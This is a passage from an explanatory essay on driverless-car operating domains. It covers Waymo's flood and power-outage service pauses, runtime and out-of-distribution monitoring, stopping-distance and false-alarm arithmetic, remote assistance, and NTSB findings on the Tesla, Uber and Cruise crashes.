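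Pausing service helps most when it happens before streets flood. In Atlanta on May 20, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. The company had operational protections against flooding, but the storm developed too fast for them. In San Francisco on November 18, Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m., after its cars had begun blocking flooded intersections. Five days later, it paused service there at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and after several days of talks with the mayor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

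Pausing service across a whole city is crude, because it also strands riders on dry streets. Waymo has said it is working on a narrower restriction that limits access to areas where flash floods could occur. The car would then rely on a map to avoid those areas, instead of having to recognise the hazard on the spot. This makes sense if the car is poor at judging water, but the company has to know which streets flood, and it loses the use of them whenever heavy rain might come.

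### Monitoring conditions from the car

The remaining limits depend on what the car can detect. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines this problem for automated trucks that travel between freight hubs. To argue that a truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its domain, the developer has to support the claims that the truck correctly classifies conditions, such as how heavily it is snowing, and compares them with the permitted ones to detect that it has left the domain. The developer must also support the claim that this detection triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the truck to a safe stop.

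The argument fails if any of its three claims is false. If each claim held 98% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold together only about 94% of the time. The paper proposes checking the argument after the trucks enter service, for example by tracking the share of snowfalls that the trucks fail to detect (the false negative rate).

Some conditions are hard to measure. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), the Georgia Tech researcher Glen Chou explains that water can scatter the light from a car's laser sensor and briefly disrupt its readings, and that Waymos, like people, can have difficulty judging how deep a puddle is. Even if a written domain gives the permitted water depth in centimetres, the car may have no reliable way to tell whether the water is within that limit. A passenger in one of the Atlanta cars said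 that it left one pool of water and a few minutes later hit another without slowing as much as she expected.

The monitor also has to check the sensors, since the output of a blocked sensor that detects nothing ahead can look much like the output from an empty road. Waymo says that if its software detects tampering with the external sensors, the car comes to a safe stop, or stays stopped, and alerts the support staff.

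### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Even if a car could measure every condition in its written domain, its learned models might not work in all of them. Ryan and McDermid made this argument using the example of street art that a program labelled as a bus. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such cases by flagging inputs unlike those a model learned from. A typical detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

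*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of these methods, describes the problem with three regions. *W* is the whole world, *C* is the part of it that makes up the operating domain, and *M* is the model of that domain that developers build when they use AI. Because *M* only approximates *C*, some situations lie inside *C* but outside *M*. A monitor that checks only the written conditions would report no problem in such a situation, although the system had never learned to handle it. For a Level 5 car, *C* would equal *W*, so any situation missing from *M* would be inside the domain.

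The same mismatch occurs in aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) concerns aircraft that use cameras to land, where a model has to find the runway in an image. The images come from the Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD) data set. Some monitors check high-level conditions, such as the state of the aircraft or its surroundings, while others check whether the image data fall within the expected ranges and distributions. The boundaries these monitors check do not always match. The paper also observes that engineers often choose machine learning because nobody can fully specify the domain. A car's written domain may therefore be least complete where the car depends most on learned models.

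A detector may itself be a learned model with its own blind spots. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves out neural detectors because they would need separate training and a separate safety argument, which would require another operating domain. A neural detector may still catch errors that the first model misses, but the two may not fail independently, especially if they learned from the same data.

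### Speed and sensing range

The faster a car goes, the earlier it has to recognise a hazard. As an illustration, suppose that a car travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a*. It covers a distance *vt* before the brakes act and *v*²/2*a* while they slow it down, so it needs a total of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose the reaction time *t* is 0.5 seconds and the deceleration *a* is 4 m/s², which is firm braking but gentler than an emergency stop on dry tarmac. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, the car travels 9 m while reacting and 40 m while braking, about 49 m in all. At 65 mph it travels 15 m and 106 m, or about 120 m. The speed is about 60% higher, but the stopping distance more than doubles because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

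The same formula gives a speed limit for any sensing range. If fog hides a stalled lorry until the car is 30 m away, the car should go no faster than about 30 mph. If the road is also slippery enough to halve the braking, the limit drops to about 22 mph. Waymo says its cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, although its stated reason is that this helps them respond to other traffic, which also slows.

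These figures are optimistic because a car may not recognise a hazard as soon as it comes into range. A flooded lane might be visible as a shiny patch from 120 m but identifiable as deep water only from much closer. A car also needs more room than the formula gives if the hazard is moving towards it.

### Missed hazards and needless stops

A monitor with a very low error rate can still make many errors if the fleet is large. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it provides more than half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 met a hazard outside the domain, 500,000 weekly trips would include 50 such trips, and a monitor that caught 98% of them would miss one each week.

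If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other trips, it causes about 500 needless stops a week. Only 49 of the roughly 550 alarms are then real, so about nine in ten are false, even though the monitor is right on 99.9% of ordinary trips. This happens because real hazards are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary trips produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The developer can change the threshold, but reducing one kind of error this way increases the other. If a more sensitive setting caught 99.8% of the hazards and raised the false-alarm rate to 1%, the fleet would miss about one hazard every ten weeks instead of one every week, but it would make 5,000 needless stops a week. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better monitor.

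A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per trip also requires a much lower rate per check. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 9,000 checks in a 15-minute trip. If the checks were independent, it could raise only one false alarm in about nine million checks. Successive camera images are very similar, so the real requirement is less strict, but developers still cannot judge a monitor by its accuracy on single images.

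Waymo's cars seem to have made both kinds of error in floods. In April 2026, one drove into floodwater in San Antonio, which led to a recall, and in May others drove into flooded streets in Atlanta. In November, Waymo's cars in San Francisco blocked intersections. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) says they seemed "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. One idled in the middle of a road, and its rider was told to stay inside. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one of the cars as disabled, so some of them may have driven into water and stalled. It is also possible that Waymo had made its cars more cautious and had exchanged one error for the other.

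### From slowing down to stopping

After an alarm, the car can slow down, choose another route or ask for help instead of stopping immediately. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) summarises several studies of such responses and concludes that a car with a fault can still be partly working. Among these studies, Jiang and colleagues connected domain monitoring to reduced forms of driving, so that a car could keep only the functions that were still safe. Lee and colleagues found that the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the way the car stopped both affected how safe the outcome was.

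A car can also leave and re-enter its domain repeatedly when conditions hover near a limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a system that counts as outside its domain when its network delay exceeds 250 milliseconds. Control engineers often address this kind of switching by using two thresholds. The car might leave automated driving at 250 milliseconds and resume only once the delay has fallen below 200.

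The situation is worse if the car never notices that it has left its operating domain. The same paper describes a hypothetical system that can still drive normally but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Nothing seems wrong until another fault occurs, and then whether the car can stop safely may depend on luck.

When a Waymo has to end its trip, it selects a stopping place as it would for an ordinary drop-off. According to the company, the software takes into account rider safety, parking law and effects such as congestion, using the detailed map and real-time conditions such as open kerb space. This works best on a street with room at the side. On a crowded street, the car may have to either keep driving in conditions it cannot handle or stop in a lane. Even a short move to the kerb can be dangerous. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

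### Why a stopped car can be dangerous

Under California's 2026 rules, a minimal risk condition is meant to reduce "the risk of a crash". Koopman and Widen object to this way of thinking about safety. A car that cannot handle a situation may lower its own risk of crashing by stopping in the road, but if it blocks a fire engine, it shifts the risk to whoever is waiting for the fire engine.

Koopman and Widen point to San Francisco, where emergency services had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by August 2023. The fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these cases harmed a person, and the counts provide little information about how long the delays were or how often human drivers cause similar ones. Koopman and Widen accept that people make all the same mistakes, but they argue that standards focused mainly on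 dangerous movement can overlook harm done by a stopped car.

Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, usually including a low enough crash risk. Another constraint might require a car to clear the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever the software calculates about the chance of a collision. A third might keep cars off a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Such rules are easier to write than a complete analysis of how a fleet affects a city, which they consider beyond the resources of most engineering teams. But somebody has to think of each constraint, and a new kind of obstruction may lead to a rule only after it has happened.

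California now requires companies to report immobilised vehicles, system failures and hard braking, according to Automotive Fleet.

### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car is unsure, it sends a request to an operations centre, where someone looks at the camera feeds and provides information or a suggestion, usually within seconds. The staff can help the car route around an obstruction or make a multi-point turn. Waymo says that for most requests, the car can proceed without help.

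California's rules distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant may advise the car, give it a new goal or tell it to stop, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Waymo describes one exception that comes close to remote driving. In very limited circumstances, its staff can move a car remotely at very low speed over a very short distance, for example from a freeway lane to the shoulder.

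Wider use of remote driving would make cars depend more on their network connection. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) explains that an automated driving system can drive without a network, but a remote driver needs a stable one, so patchy coverage can split the remote driver's operating domain into "islands". The paper proposes combining automated and remote driving so that each covers some of the other's gaps. Remote assistance also needs a connection, and California requires a company's safety case to state the average and maximum delays between its cars and its assistants.

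A remote assistant can usually help only if the car sends a request, so remote assistance works better when the car's software registers uncertainty than when it makes an error with high confidence. If the software classifies deep water as a wet road, for example, nothing triggers a request, and the assistant may not learn about the flood until the car is in it.

Remote operators can also move cars that are in the way. Under the California statute reproduced by FindLaw, a remote operator must be able to immobilise a car, let an emergency official move it or make it move as the official directs. The operator must also have "situational awareness" of all the company's driverless cars on public roads, which is difficult when hundreds of them need help at once.

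### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Videos showed Waymos stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, and Fortune (2025) reported that some had halted in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

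Koopman and Widen had raised this possibility the year before. They described earlier cases of many robotaxis getting stranded together, including one that people attributed to a nearby concert overloading the mobile phone network. They asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or the power to traffic signals.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the outage, gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm their choice before they crossed. So many requests came in at once that they formed a backlog, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars,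 and they had worked in smaller outages.

If requests arrive at λ per minute and the staff can answer μ per minute, the backlog grows by λ − μ every minute for as long as λ is larger. While a car waits, it holds up traffic, including other robotaxis. Stanford CIS noticed robotaxis blocking one another during the outage and pointed out that staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

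Waymo paused its service that day and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Its post says this was a response to the city's appeal for people to stay off the streets. KTVU adds that the mayor had asked Waymo's chief executive to remove the cars. The 7,000 crossings show that the basic rule for dark signals often worked, but Waymo did not disclose how many cars got stuck or for how long, so its post gives no failure rate.

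The company began sending the fleet more information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate more closely with the city and update its training for first responders. The software change should reduce the number of requests, but it may also remove a human check from some difficult intersections. Police were directing traffic by hand during the outage, and a car that applies the four-way-stop rule too readily could fail to obey an officer.

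The cars had not left their approved operating domain, which covered all types of road at all hours and did not require working traffic lights. A single car could often cope with a dark junction, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars needing help at once. My earlier calculation of needless stops has the same weakness, because it spreads them evenly over a week, while a power cut or a storm can concentrate them in an hour. Mass stops have happened outside San Francisco too. In April 2026, at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

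### Software instead of a rail

The first feature of the amusement park was a physical barrier. A geofence comes fairly close to one for streets and districts, since the planner cannot choose a road it has no access to. It can also do things a rail can't, such as close a street within minutes. But a geofence works only while the software and the car's positioning system do, whereas Autopia's rail still holds the car if everything else on the car fails.

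Nothing like a ride's rail keeps a driverless car out of deep water or off a closed ramp. The car has to recognise these limits itself, and how reliably it does so depends on how well the developer trained and tested it. An inspector can see whether a rail is broken, but needs a great deal of data to find out whether the car's monitoring system misses one hazard in fifty.

In November 2026, a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. The road was on the car's map, and neither the geofence nor the on-board software kept it behind the police. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to the California Highway Patrol, several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed behind them with the other traffic.

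## What crash investigations found outside and inside the domain

Crash investigations can explain why a car failed, but not how often such failures happen. The most detailed American reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that determines the probable causes of accidents. It recommends changes but cannot require them, and it does not assign blame. By law, courts cannot use its crash reports as evidence in claims for damages. A separate agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), handles recalls.

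### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling along a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph without braking and passed underneath it, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), either driver had about ten seconds in which to prevent the crash.

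Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that holds a set speed, keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead and steers within the lane. Tesla had not designed it to recognise a vehicle crossing the car's path, and the car's separate emergency braking could not do so reliably either. This was normal at the time. None of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked said that its emergency braking on models up to 2016 was meant for crossing traffic. In January 2017, the agency closed its inquiry into 43,781 Teslas (NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017)) after finding no defect in the design.

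A system with this weakness can still be reasonably safe on a motorway, where no traffic crosses. In its manual, Tesla limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, which drivers enter and leave by ramps. The road at Williston had a central reservation, but side roads joined it directly.

The NTSB distinguishes between hard constraints, which the software enforced, and soft constraints, which Tesla only wrote down. Under the hard constraints, for example, Autopilot would not start unless the driver had fastened the seat belt, and it held the car to 45 mph where it could not detect a speed limit. Tesla's restriction on road type was a soft constraint.

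The car had a map that classified roads. Earlier in the trip, the software classified a two-lane road with no central divider as "non-preferred" and allowed at most 5 mph over the limit. It classified the highway where the crash happened as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph there. The classification seems to have depended on a divider, while the manual specified ramps, so the software's standard for a suitable road was looser than the manual's.

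Autopilot checked the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings, six of which escalated to a chime, but never reached the point of switching itself off. A driver could evidently keep the system running by touching the wheel every few minutes. As the NTSB points out, a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. Investigators depended on Tesla for these figures because only Tesla had the software to read the car's data.

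The board said the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to his relying too much on the automation. It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him use it in ways that went against the manufacturer's guidance.

In September 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. It also asked the manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether a driver was paying attention, and asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying that the safeguards were in place.

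Tesla had already changed the warnings by then. From September 2016, the warnings came sooner, and after three of them the steering function became unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Drivers could still use the function on any road with clear enough lane markings.

### Delray Beach, 2019

On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph on a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, where the limit was 55. A lorry pulled out of a farm driveway and started to cross. As at Williston, the car passed under the trailer without braking, and the driver died.

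NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the road as "clearly outside" Autopilot's operating domain. Tesla had by then stated in its manual that the system was for limited-access highways with no cross traffic. The five-mile stretch of highway around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways joining it and 17 openings in the central reservation. Around 100 large commercial vehicles used the farm's entrance every day.

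The driver had switched on the steering function only 9.9 seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. It gave no warning because, at that speed, the first warning came after about 25 seconds, in which the car would cover nearly half a mile. The NTSB's Williston report mentions a new United Nations rule that required a first warning after 15 seconds, which would also have been too late here.

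A road restriction would have acted earlier, by preventing the software from taking over the steering. The driver might have been inattentive anyway, but the board thought his inattention probably came from relying too much on Autopilot. His wife said he had been vigilant when she rode with him, and he drove this route to work every day.

The board used harsher wording than in 2017. It said that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for contributed to the crash, as did NHTSA's failure to develop a method for checking such limits.

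### Who decides where driver assistance may be used

By January 2020, the NTSB had rated the other five manufacturers' responses to its recommendations as acceptable, but Tesla had not officially responded. During the investigation of another fatal Autopilot crash, which happened in Mountain View, California, in 2018, Tesla argued that operating-domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment" (quoted by the NTSB). It said drivers could safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads as long as they remained attentive.

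Tesla attributed this position to SAE's J3016, but that is hard to reconcile with the standard. SAE gives Level 2 systems a limited operating domain, and the NTSB cites the same document on the need for manufacturers to define it. Tesla's practical argument is better, because a person is driving at Level 2 and, if attentive, can brake for a lorry that the system misses. People use ordinary cruise control on this basis on all sorts of roads.

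Tesla's argument depends on the driver staying attentive on roads where the system's known weakness is most likely to matter. But research cited by the NTSB shows that people are bad at monitoring automation, particularly when nothing happens for long periods.

The NTSB also disagreed with how federal policy applied the concept. NHTSA's 2016 guidance on operating domains mainly covered Levels 3 to 5, but the NTSB argued that Level 2 systems have more limitations and should also keep to their domains. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had made a similar argument to NHTSA, writing that systems should enforce their own limits instead of relying on users.

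NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a way to verify such limits. It would use its powers if it found a pattern of defects or a system that did not perform as designed. The second condition is hard to apply to these crashes, because Autopilot did perform as designed at Williston, but on a road it was not designed for.

Restricting driver assistance to freeways would not prevent every such crash. The Mountain View car was on a freeway, the kind of road the manual allowed. The NTSB listed the operating domain among the safety issues in that case, along with driver distraction and the limits of the collision-avoidance system.

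### The December 2023 recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. NHTSA had concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. A software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver, including when the steering function was on away from controlled-access highways. It could also temporarily suspend the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

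The update only partly met the NTSB's request from six years earlier. It varied how closely the driver was supervised by type of road, but a driver could still switch the system on where there was cross traffic. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

### The Key Largo verdict

On April 25, 2019, less than two months after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

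An intersection is a clear case of cross traffic, so this crash belongs with the other two in Florida. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The award against Tesla was about $243 million: $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

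Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still open in November 2026. The company argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The other side says the jury heard enough evidence to find that defects in the car led to the crash and that Autopilot's marketing misled the driver about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

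Business groups have sided with Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If those include road restrictions, the objection is debatable, because in 2017 General Motors began selling a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped freeways. No regulation required Tesla to restrict its system this way, though.

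A verdict is weaker evidence about engineering than an NTSB report, because jurors choose between two sides' experts and an appeals court may overturn the result for reasons unrelated to the car. But the NTSB could only recommend that Tesla enforce its written limits, whereas a large award, if it survives appeal, gives every manufacturer a financial reason to enforce its own.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat alone in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if needed.

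The Uber test car that crashed in Tempe was inside its domain. According to the NTSB, Uber restricted testing in the area to mapped routes, ordinary roads and speeds of up to 45 mph, and ruled out heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict testing in the dark. On the night of the crash, the road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route. Uber's software would not switch on outside the mapped routes, so Uber had built in the kind of location restriction that the NTSB wanted from Tesla.

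The failure was in how the software interpreted what it detected. It first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a likely goal and combined this with the object's past positions to predict its path. For instance, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It treated anything in the "other" class as stationary.

Two design choices made this dangerous. When an object changed class, the software discarded the object's past positions and started again. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

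The car's records show how it classified her in the last six seconds before the crash. Most of the classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
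| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back from braking |
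| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no history and, at first, as stationary. Even when it kept one classification long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road, as vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually do.

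The car had plenty of room to stop when it first detected the pedestrian, about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. With a half-second reaction and Uber's maximum braking of 7 m/s², a car at 44 mph needs about 38 metres to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres were left, and braking alone would have taken 27.

### The second before braking

The software also delayed braking in those last 22 metres. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, worked out another path or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

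Uber told investigators that it did this because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It accepted more missed hazards in exchange for fewer needless stops, and relied on a person to deal with the hazards the car missed.

After that one second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, with no provision for braking hard just to make a crash less severe. In an idealised case, full braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, and the energy by about four-fifths. The real reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take time to reach full force and Uber limited how quickly braking could increase.

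The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars shared frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the results probably overstate how well the system would have worked. They still suggest that a much simpler system than Uber's might have saved her.

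### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that she did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

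In a re-enactment, a police officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. Driving slowly and knowing where to look made the colleague easier to see, but the board also found nothing that would have blocked the operator's view.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed the conditions around her. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the video of its operators. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Like the Tesla drivers, the operator had to watch a system that usually worked. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode.

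Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if each trip was a full lap. That is more than ten times the test mileage that California now requires with a safety driver. Despite all this testing on one short loop, Uber did not fix the way its software handled people crossing between junctions. Such crossings were not especially rare. A count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day along that section, although a nearby concert may have raised the number.

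The road had features that Uber did not control. Brick paving in the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the spot where the woman crossed, although signs directed people to the crossing 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks, a change the owner of an amusement park could have made before opening.

Uber ended its Tempe operations in May 2018. It then changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard to lessen the impact of an unavoidable crash. It also put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

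The board asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, from everyone testing such systems on public roads, and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators. Arizona still had no such process at the time of the board's report. These recommendations addressed whether Uber and its car were fit to operate within their operating domain, and none would have narrowed that domain.

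### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which was in the next lane and about one car length behind. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the report found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. It detected the first collision and slowed slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit the woman.

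The car then stopped. If it had stayed there, the case would mostly concern a human driver. But the software classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over with the woman still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her (Fortune). Exponent identified errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. According to Fox Business, the car would have made an emergency stop without these errors instead of continuing.

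Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. After a minor side impact, clearing the lane protects the passengers and everyone behind. The manoeuvre was harmful here because the car's system had misidentified what had just happened. A human driver might also have failed to realise that someone was under the car, but most people who had just hit a pedestrian would get out and look.

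### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise met officials the next morning. It played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but its staff did not mention the dragging, according to Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report. Poor connections kept some officials from seeing that part of the video (ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

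That conclusion warrants some caution. Writing for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. He also noted that Cruise did describe the dragging in a written report to NHTSA 30 days after the crash. Its earlier filings had omitted it. Cruise admitted in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine.

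Newspaper accounts of the report deserve some caution too. Dan Luu read five news stories about it, then skimmed the report itself, and suspected that four of the stories were written by people who had not read it.

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly, it said, because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at the meeting on October 3 (TipRanks' *GM's Cruise accepts Quinn Emanuel's conclusions on October 2 incident*). In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. The CPUC ordered the company to explain why it should not face penalties, and Cruise offered a settlement in January 2024. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

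If a company leaves the worst part of a crash out of its report, the regulator cannot judge whether the fault was specific to one unusual collision or would recur anywhere in the domain. The state could not tell, so it was reasonable to suspend the permit, which closed the whole domain.

### What a boundary can prevent

In the three Florida crashes, people used driver assistance on roads where its makers knew it had a serious weakness. Software limits on where the system could operate would have prevented much of this use. The car could already look up its location and the type of road, so the limits would not have required better sensors or a better model. Some drivers would still have been inattentive, but without a system that encouraged inattention.

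The cars in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were driving where their developers intended, in conditions their developers had accepted. A geographic boundary would have prevented the crashes only by keeping the cars off those streets altogether.

Excluding pedestrians outside crossings from Uber's written domain would not have helped, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Similarly, a rule against moving with a person under the car would not help a Cruise car whose software had classified the collision as a minor side impact.

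A speed limit can reduce harm even when the developer does not know what will go wrong. Uber's car had 22 metres left when it predicted a collision. At 25 mph, it could have stopped in about 9 metres of full braking, or about 16 if the braking built up gradually. These distances exclude the one-second delay, which would have used up half of the 22 metres, but any impact would still have been much slower. Uber gave up most of this protection by allowing 45 mph. Low speed therefore matters more in the amusement park than the comparison suggests, since it protects people from mistakes made inside the fence.

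### People who never chose to take part

At Autopia, everyone near a moving car has queued to be there. The Tesla drivers at Williston and Delray Beach had at least bought their cars and switched Autopilot on, even if they did not understand its limits. The woman in Tempe was crossing the road illegally, and drugs may have affected her judgement, but she had not agreed to take part in a test of an automated car. The woman in San Francisco had not chosen to be near the robotaxi either; a stranger's car threw her in front of it.

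The fourth feature of the amusement park is missing in both cases, and also in Key Largo, where the victims were standing beside a parked car. The crashes at Williston, Delray Beach, Key Largo, Tempe and San Francisco killed or severely injured six people. Four of them were outside the automated car and had no say in whether it was there. These are famous cases and not a representative sample, so the proportion means little for robotaxis in general. But the cases do show that a company cannot justify the risk by its customers' consent, since many of the people exposed are not customers.

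## What recalls and defect inquiries of 2025 and 2026 show

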